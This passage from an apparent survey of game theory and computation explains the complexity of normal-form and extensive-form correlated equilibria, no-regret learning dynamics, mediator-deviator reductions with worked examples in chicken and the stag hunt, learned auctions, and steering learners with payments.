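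When players see their whole plans, a mediator may also need an enormous number of different plans. Cheval and colleagues show this with a formula such as "($x_1$ and $x_2$) or (not $x_2$)". They construct a game whose best NFCE has a welfare of 1 if the formula is true under every assignment, and less otherwise. One player assigns values to the variables, another justifies the formula, and each variable has a checker. Chance picks one of many small tests, each of which asks the assigner for the value of one variable. Welfare is 1 if the players pass the test and 0 if they don't. There are three kinds of test:

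- **Justification.** The justifier names one of the formula's alternatives without knowing which variable the assigner was asked about. They pass if the value is compatible with this alternative.
- **Memory.** The checker of a later variable must repeat the value.
- **Betting.** The variable's own checker can decline to bet, which passes the test and pays the checker 0, or can bet on the value, which fails the test and wins or loses 1.

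The mediator draws the plans before chance picks the test. To pass every justification test, the justifier's alternative must be true under the whole assignment. To pass every memory test, each checker's plan must contain the values of all earlier variables. If these made the checker's own variable more likely to have one value than the other, the checker would bet. Each variable must therefore be true half of the time whatever the earlier values are, so the mediator must use all $2^n$ assignments equally often. With 50 variables, that is more than $10^{15}$ assignments, and the formula must be true under every one.

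The proof of PSPACE-hardness uses a standard PSPACE-complete problem, which is to decide whether statements such as "for every $x_1$ there is an $x_2$ such that the formula is true" are true. The game has checkers only for the "for every" variables, so the mediator can choose the values of the other variables in response to earlier ones. The proof needs chance moves and no fixed limit on the number of players. Cheval and colleagues also claimed the result for games without chance moves, but withdrew that claim when they found a gap in its proof.

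In an EFCE, a checker who is deciding whether to bet has not heard the earlier values, so the mediator could pass the betting tests with only two opposite assignments, each used half the time. More generally, the incentive constraints of an EFCE involve only polynomially many probabilities, which a mediator can always reproduce by mixing polynomially many combinations of plans. A list of these combinations is a short certificate, so the threshold question for an EFCE is in NP.

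Florian Horn later proved that the threshold question for an NFCE is EXPTIME-complete, as *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2026) reports. Writing out the payoff table and solving the linear program for correlated equilibria takes exponential time, and Horn's result means no method can avoid exponential time in general. EXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

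This reverses the order of difficulty in payoff tables, where the best correlated equilibrium is easier to find than the best Nash equilibrium. In trees with many players and chance moves, finding the best Nash equilibrium is complete for $\exists\mathbb{R}$, the existential theory of the reals. Since this class lies within PSPACE, the PSPACE-hardness result already made the best NFCE harder to find, unless the two classes are equal. After Horn's result, it is harder unless $\exists\mathbb{R}$ equals EXPTIME. The reason is that independent players can describe their strategies briefly, with one probability for each action at each information set, while a mediator who correlates complete plans may have no such short description.

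### Finding some NFCE

An exponentially long description isn't necessary if any NFCE will do. In November 2026 Cheval and colleagues, working with an OpenAI model, proved that finding some NFCE is in PPAD, for any number of players. The method has four steps:

1. Find an approximate Nash equilibrium with an extremely small error, which is a problem in PPAD.
2. Rewrite each player's strategy as a mixture of a few complete plans.
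3. With many players, drawing these plans independently could still produce exponentially many combinations. Replace this distribution by one that uses few combinations but leaves the gain from every deviation unchanged.
4. Keep these combinations and solve a linear program for new probabilities. The error in step 1 is small enough to guarantee that an exact NFCE exists on the same combinations.

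The paper includes a two-player game whose tree has 27 nodes. Each player has 16 plans, so the payoff table has 256 cells. The general bound guarantees an NFCE that uses at most 41 of them.

It is still unknown whether finding an NFCE is PPAD-hard or possible in polynomial time. Cheval and colleagues proved that the problem is PPAD-complete for two players if the answer may list only up to a certain number of combinations. Their game starts with a public coin toss. On heads, the players play a given table game. On tails, each player chooses one of $m$ labels, and player 1 wins if the labels match and player 2 wins otherwise. In equilibrium, neither player can predict anything about the other's label, even from their own full plan, and this requires at least $m^2$ combinations. If the limit is only slightly higher, the mediator can barely correlate the players' actions in the table game, so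 these actions form an approximate Nash equilibrium. For a table with five actions per player, the proof uses 1,024 labels, so an equilibrium needs at least 1,048,576 combinations, and the limit is 1,056,784. With payoffs between 0 and 1, neither player can gain more than about 0.06 by deviating in the table game.

A player's possible weights in the sequence form make up a polytope, a many-sided solid. Games on trees are therefore a special case of the previous section's games on polytopes, for which finding an approximate correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete. The hard part of that proof is recovering a fixed point of a function $f$ from a set of points that are only averages of each other's values under $f$. For example, if $f$ rotates a disc, a ring of points can satisfy this condition although none is near the fixed point in the centre.

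Anagnostides and colleagues deal with such rings by slowing the function down so that each step covers only a small distance $\alpha$. A cycle of $k$ points is then at most $k\alpha$ wide. The steps around the cycle add up to zero, and they are nearly equal because the points are close together. Each step must therefore be close to zero even before the slowing, so every point is nearly a fixed point of $f$. For more complicated sets of points, they run several copies side by side at different speeds. This proof also needs a limit on the number of combinations in the answer, because even a slow cycle can be wide if it has enough points. It relies on polytopes and payoffs more general than those of game trees, so it doesn't settle whether finding some NFCE of a tree is equally hard.

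## Computing the best equilibrium by learning

The linear programs for large game trees can have too many variables to solve directly. A common alternative is to simulate players who play the game many times and improve their strategies after each round. A player's regret measures how much better they could have done. If $u(x, y)$ is the row player's payoff and the players use strategies $x_t$ and $y_t$ in round $t$, the row player's regret after $T$ rounds is

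$$\max_x \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(x, y_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(x_t, y_t).$$

The first term is the total payoff of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. In chicken, stopping gives a driver 6 if the other driver stops and 2 otherwise, while going gives 7 if the other driver stops and 0 otherwise. Suppose the other driver stopped in four rounds out of ten. Always stopping would have given 4 × 6 + 6 × 2 = 36, and always going would have given 4 × 7 = 28. A driver who got 30 therefore has a regret of 6.

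With a no-regret algorithm, a player's average regret per round tends to zero however the other players behave. In multiplicative weights, one such algorithm, the player starts by mixing evenly over all actions. After each round, they multiply each action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the payoff the action would have given, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and there are $m$ actions, a suitable step size keeps the total regret over $T$ rounds below $\sqrt{T \ln m}$. With 100 actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 215, or 0.02 per round.

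### Two learners in a zero-sum game

Suppose both players of a zero-sum game learn in this way. Let $r$ and $s$ be the average regrets of the row and column players, $\bar u$ the row player's average payoff, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ the players' average strategies.

1. No row pays more than $\bar u + r$ against $\bar y$, because always playing that row would have given an average regret above $r$.
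2. By the same argument for the column player, no column holds $\bar x$ below $\bar u - s$.
3. The row player therefore gets between $\bar u - s$ and $\bar u + r$ when $\bar x$ meets $\bar y$, and no deviation by either player moves the payoff beyond the limit in that player's favour. Neither player can gain more than $r + s$.

The average strategies are thus an approximate minimax equilibrium whose error tends to zero. In the example with 100 actions per player, the error after 10,000 rounds is at most about 0.043.

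Counterfactual regret minimisation is a method for game trees that runs a small learning algorithm at each information set. Libratus, which beat top professionals at two-player no-limit poker, computed its strategy with a version of this method.

### What learners reach in other games

Outside zero-sum games, the players' average strategies may not be close to any equilibrium. Suppose the drivers in chicken take turns, so that one goes in odd rounds and the other in even rounds. Each gets 4.5 on average, more than the 4 from always stopping or the 3.5 from always going, so neither has any regret. But each driver's average strategy is to stop half the time, and the best response to that is always to stop, so the average strategies are not an equilibrium.

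The joint record of play does approach an equilibrium. If a mediator picks a past round at random and tells the players to repeat what they did then, a player who ignores this advice and always takes one action gains at most their average regret. As every player's average regret approaches zero, the record therefore approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) also describes a stronger condition based on swap regret, which measures how much a player would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. If every player's average swap regret approaches zero, the record approaches a correlated equilibrium.

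Low regret does not guarantee high welfare. If two hunters in the stag hunt start by choosing stag or hare with equal probability, hare has the higher average payoff, so both shift towards it, which makes stag even less attractive. They end in the hare equilibrium with little regret, even though it has the lowest welfare. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations of a version of the stag hunt from four starting points. The learners ended in the worst equilibrium from three of them.

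Learners who want high welfare also face a computational limit. The players randomise independently in each round, so $T$ rounds produce a mixture of $T$ independent pairs of strategies. Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm (2024), in *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning*, studied how good such a mixture can be in a two-player game where each player has $n$ actions. With $n$ rounds, the mixture can be any distribution over outcomes, because every such distribution is a mixture of $n$ independent pairs, one for each row. A linear program finds the best coarse correlated equilibrium, and the players could then play it over those rounds. With only $n^{0.99}$ rounds, or any other power of $n$ below 1, it is NP-hard to come close to the best welfare achievable in that many rounds.

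Their proof extends Gilboa and Zemel's translation of the committee problem into a game. A good mixture of $T$ pairs yields a compatible committee at least $1/(2T)$ times as large as the largest one. Finding a committee even that large is NP-hard when $T$ is much smaller than $n$. This hardness result requires the errors in equilibrium and welfare to shrink polynomially as $n$ grows. For a fixed small error and a fixed number of rounds, they showed that the task takes time $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$ if the planted clique conjecture holds. These limits hold even if the players know the whole game and coordinate their learning.

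When players have too many strategies to list, even some correlated equilibria can take too long to learn. In *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Anagnostides and colleagues proved that a learner whose strategies are points in $d$ dimensions may need a number of rounds exponential in $d$ to reduce its average swap regret to one over a polynomial in $d$. This bound holds without assumptions such as P ≠ NP. Reducing ordinary regret doesn't take exponentially many rounds, so players can still learn coarse correlated equilibria.

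### Games in which learners do well anyway

In some games, any no-regret learning method guarantees good welfare. Roughgarden's smoothness method bounds the welfare of the worst Nash equilibrium using only the fact that no player gains by always playing their part of the best outcome. The same argument works for no-regret learners, so the bound applies to them too. In the stag hunt, the combined payoff of learners with vanishing regret therefore averages at least 3.2, the same bound as for equilibria.

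Anagnostides and Sandholm found that if the method guarantees the full highest welfare, learning also leads to a Nash equilibrium. They use optimistic algorithms, which count the latest payoffs twice, as a forecast of the next round. The argument has four steps:

1. In such a game, take any strategies and let each player consider switching alone to their part of the best outcome. The payoffs they would get add up to at least the current welfare.
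2. The players' regrets therefore never add up to less than zero.
3. Under optimistic learning, the sum of the regrets is at most a constant minus a term that grows whenever anyone changes strategy. Since the sum can't fall below zero, the total amount of change is limited.
4. After enough rounds, there must be one in which the strategies hardly change. At that point no player has much to gain by deviating.

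Two-player zero-sum games meet this condition once we add a constant to make welfare positive. In three-player zero-sum games, which can be hard to solve, the first step can fail.

The condition holds approximately in many games with a large number of players. It is enough that welfare is nearly full and that no player can change another's payoff by more than an amount that shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of players. For 10,000 players, $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.01. In general, the result only guarantees that almost all players are nearly at a best response. If 1% of 10,000 players are exceptions, those 100 players might still gain a lot by switching.

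In other games, players need help to reach the best equilibrium. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (2026) has them exchange messages over a changing network to seek the pure Nash equilibrium with the highest welfare. Its test case is a seven-player game with three pure equilibria of different welfare, all worse than the best outcome. The best of these equilibria would be easy to find from the whole payoff table, so the difficulty here comes from each player having only part of the information.

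### A mediator against a deviator

In *Computing Optimal Equilibria and Mechanisms via Learning in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, Zhang and colleagues turned the search for the best equilibrium into a two-player zero-sum game. One player is a mediator, who chooses a distribution $\mu$ of recommendations. The other is a deviator, who looks for a profitable way to disobey on behalf of each real player. The mediator's score is

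$$W(\mu) - \lambda \sum_i g_i(\mu),$$

where $W(\mu)$ is the welfare if everyone obeys, $g_i(\mu)$ is the most that player $i$ can gain by disobeying alone, and $\lambda$ is a penalty. The gains are never negative, because the deviator can always obey.

In chicken, always telling both drivers to stop gives a welfare of 12, but each driver would gain 1 by going, so the score is $12 - 2\lambda$. In the best correlated equilibrium nobody gains by disobeying, so its score is 10.5 whatever the penalty is:

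| Penalty $\lambda$ | Always "both stop" | Best correlated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 10.5 |
| 1/2 | 11 | 10.5 |
| 3/4 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10.5 |

Once $\lambda$ exceeds 3/4, the best correlated equilibrium has the highest score of any distribution. This threshold equals the multiplier on each driver's switch from stop to go in the dual linear program. If we set $\lambda = 3/2$, the deviator's best strategy is to disobey "stop" half the time, which makes the effective multiplier 3/4 again.

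Zhang and colleagues proved that every game has a critical penalty above which the mediator's optimal strategies are exactly the best equilibria. This penalty can be large. It also depends on the units of the players' payoffs, so halving those payoffs without changing the mediator's objective doubles it.

To turn the score into a game with $n$ players, we toss a coin. On heads, everyone obeys, and the mediator gets twice the welfare plus $2\lambda$ times the players' total payoff. On tails, the deviator takes the place of a randomly chosen player, and the mediator loses $2\lambda n$ times that player's payoff. The mediator doesn't see the coin. For "both stop" with $\lambda = 1$, heads gives 24 + 24 = 48 and tails gives −4 × 7 = −28, so the average is 10, as in the table.

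The mediator and the deviator can now both use no-regret algorithms. A larger penalty makes disobedience less profitable, but it also increases the range of payoffs and therefore slows down learning. With ordinary algorithms, welfare falls short of the optimum by at most about $\lambda/\sqrt T$, while players can gain up to about $1/\lambda + 1/\sqrt T$ by disobeying. Choosing $\lambda = T^{1/4}$ balances the two errors. Optimistic algorithms learn faster and allow a larger penalty:

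| Method | Penalty | Error | Rounds needed for a tenth of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, average strategy | $T^{1/4}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ | 10,000 times as many |
| Optimistic, average strategy | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{-1/2}$ | 100 times as many |
| Optimistic, final strategy | $T^{1/4}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ | 10,000 times as many |

The result in the last row would be impossible without a mediator, unless PPAD problems have polynomial-time algorithms. If players randomise independently and settle on fixed strategies, they have found an approximate Nash equilibrium, and finding one is PPAD-hard even for two players when the error must be small enough. A mediator's strategy can correlate the players' actions even in a single round.

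*Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (2026) combines a penalty with no-regret learning in the same way for games with infinitely many players, where no single player affects the population as a whole.

### A sequence of smaller games

Deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error, usually can't solve a game precisely enough when the penalty is large. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave a second method that avoids large payoffs. It fixes a welfare target $\tau$ and lets the deviator object either that welfare falls short of $\tau$ or that some player would gain by disobeying. If an equilibrium reaches the target, the mediator can answer every objection and the value of the game is zero; otherwise the value is negative.

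For chicken with a target of 11, suppose the mediator tells both drivers to stop with probability $a$, and otherwise tells one of them, chosen by a fair coin, to go. The shortfall is $2 - 3a$, and a driver can gain $2a - 1$ by disobeying. The mediator does best at $a = 3/5$, where the shortfall and the gain are both 0.2, so the value is −0.2 and no correlated equilibrium has a welfare of 11. With a target of 10, the value is zero. Halving the range of possible targets after each game locates the best welfare to within 1% of the initial range after seven games. If the original payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the payoffs in these games stay between −2 and 2.

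### Experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with a penalty on 23 instances of eight games, including poker, battleship and a ridesharing game, and on seven kinds of equilibrium. They compared it with a linear program, and stopped each run when the error fell to 1% of the payoff range or after an hour. These are some of their times for the best extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE), in which the mediator recommends each move as a player reaches it:

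| Game | Nodes in the tree | Linear program | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 12,688 | 21 min 25 s | 6.8 s |
| Battleship | 254,239 | 3 min 40 s | 45 s |
| Bridge | 910,737 | over an hour | 13 s |
| Ridesharing | 6,238 | over an hour | over an hour |

The learning times are for the fastest of several settings, so a user who first has to find a good setting would need longer.

They also designed an auction that sells two items, one after the other, to two bidders. Each bidder has a budget of 1 and values each item at 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. The mediator is now the seller, and the objective is revenue instead of welfare. After 10,000 rounds with $\lambda = 25$, learning produced an auction in which bidders can gain essentially nothing by misreporting their values. It earns more than every second-price auction they considered, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. The learned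 auction gives an item away in 8% of cases, which can encourage bidders to spend their budgets earlier.

A larger version with four rounds was too big for exact methods. Zhang and colleagues combined the sequence of games with deep reinforcement learning and found an auction with revenue of about 1.1, while no second-price auction earned more than 1. The method with a single large penalty did not work with deep learning.

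### Why the problem is still hard

The best EFCE is NP-hard to find, even by learning. The bounds above are on the number of rounds, but a single round can take exponential time because the mediator's strategy may have an exponentially long description. This description can be that long in normal-form games with many players and in extensive-form games where the mediator has imperfect recall.

The ridesharing game in the table has only 6,238 nodes, yet neither method found its best EFCE within an hour. Learning took 0.01 seconds to find the same game's best certification equilibrium, in which the mediator remembers everything.

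The reduction also does not find the best Nash equilibrium, because it relies on averaging the mediator's strategies, which can produce correlated play even when the players act independently under each strategy.

### Steering learners with payments

So far the learners have been parts of a computation. If they are real players making their own choices, a mediator can still influence them with payments. In their paper on steering, Zhang and colleagues assume that the mediator knows the game and that each player's average regret, counting the payments, tends to zero.

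To steer the stag hunt towards stag, the mediator promises 4 to any hunter who hunts stag while the other hunts hare. Each hunter's payoffs become:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| **Hare** | 3 | 2 |

Hunting stag is now better by at least 1 whatever the other hunter does, so each round of hunting hare adds at least 1 to a hunter's regret. If the regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 200, each hunter has hunted hare at most 200 times. The mediator has then paid each of them at most 800, or 0.08 per round, and it pays nothing more once both always hunt stag.

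In other games, the target equilibrium may leave a player indifferent between two actions. The mediator then adds a small bonus $\alpha$ for playing the target action. If regret is about $\sqrt T$, players miss the target in a fraction of about $1/(\alpha\sqrt T)$ of the rounds, and the average payment is about $\alpha$ plus this fraction. Setting $\alpha = T^{-1/4}$ makes both the fraction of misses and the average payment shrink in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$.

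The average payment can vanish, but the total can't stay below a fixed budget. If the bad equilibrium remains an equilibrium under the promised payments, players may keep returning to it. To prevent this, the mediator must offer enough to make some player deviate, and the players can respond so that they collect a substantial payment. A limited number of such rounds uses up the budget.

Payments alone can also fail when the best equilibrium is mixed. Suppose two players get 1 each for matching colours and −1 each otherwise, while a bystander loses 10 when they match. Welfare is −8 after a match and −2 after a mismatch. In the best equilibrium, both players choose at random, but they can settle on matching unless the mediator keeps paying them. If the mediator can also give private recommendations, it can steer players to any mixed Nash equilibrium or EFCE.

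Steering in a tree is harder if the mediator sees only the moves players actually make. It can't reward a player for what they would have done elsewhere, and the situations where a reward would help may rarely occur. For any fixed limit on the payment per round, there is a game in which steering fails. If the limit may grow as $T^{1/8}$, the average payment falls as $T^{-1/8}$. In most of the simulations, with original payoffs between 0 and 1, a limit of 8 was enough to bring the learners to the exact equilibrium.

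### Steering without knowing the payoffs

A mediator may not know what the players want. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed that it can find out by playing a zero-sum game against one player. The mediator lowers the payment for the action the player chooses and raises the payments for the others. Suppose a player values two actions at 0.7 and 0.3, and the payments must average 1. The payments then approach 0.8 and 1.2 on average, which makes both actions worth 1.5 to the player. The mediator can infer from the 0.4 gap between the average payments that the player values the first action 0.4 more than the second.

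With several players, the mediator pays the others to hold their actions fixed in the meantime. The number of rounds needed is polynomial in the size of the payoff table and grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for an error of $\varepsilon$. The mediator can then steer the players to the outcome with the highest welfare minus payments, falling short of the optimum by an average of about $T^{-1/4}$ per round over $T$ rounds.

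This outcome need not be an equilibrium of the original game, because it may be worthwhile for the mediator to keep paying. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the stag hunt, paying each hunter 1 is just enough to make them hunt stag. Welfare minus payments is then 8 − 2 = 6, compared with 4 if both hunt hare. Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved that, against some no-regret learners, even a mediator who knows the game can't do better in the long run than the best arrangement of this kind.

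*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, November 2026) extended this approach to game trees. The mediator doesn't know the players' payoffs and sees only their moves, but it learns enough about the payoffs to compute the best EFCE and steer the players to it. Over $T$ rounds, the shortfall from the best value falls as $T^{-1/4}$ and the average payment as $T^{-1/8}$, so cutting the average payment to a tenth takes 100 million times as many rounds.

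These rates also leave out a factor that depends on the game. The mediator has to test how much each action is worth to a player under every combination of complete plans that reaches the decision. In the two-card game from the discussion of game trees, this means 44 tests, each lasting many rounds. The number of plans grows exponentially with the number of cards, so learning the payoffs this way is feasible only for small trees.

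Both methods for unknown payoffs also assume that players have no regret for each of the mediator's signals separately. A player can achieve this by treating each signal as its own learning problem. People who carry habits from one situation to the next may not meet this condition, in which case the guarantees don't apply.
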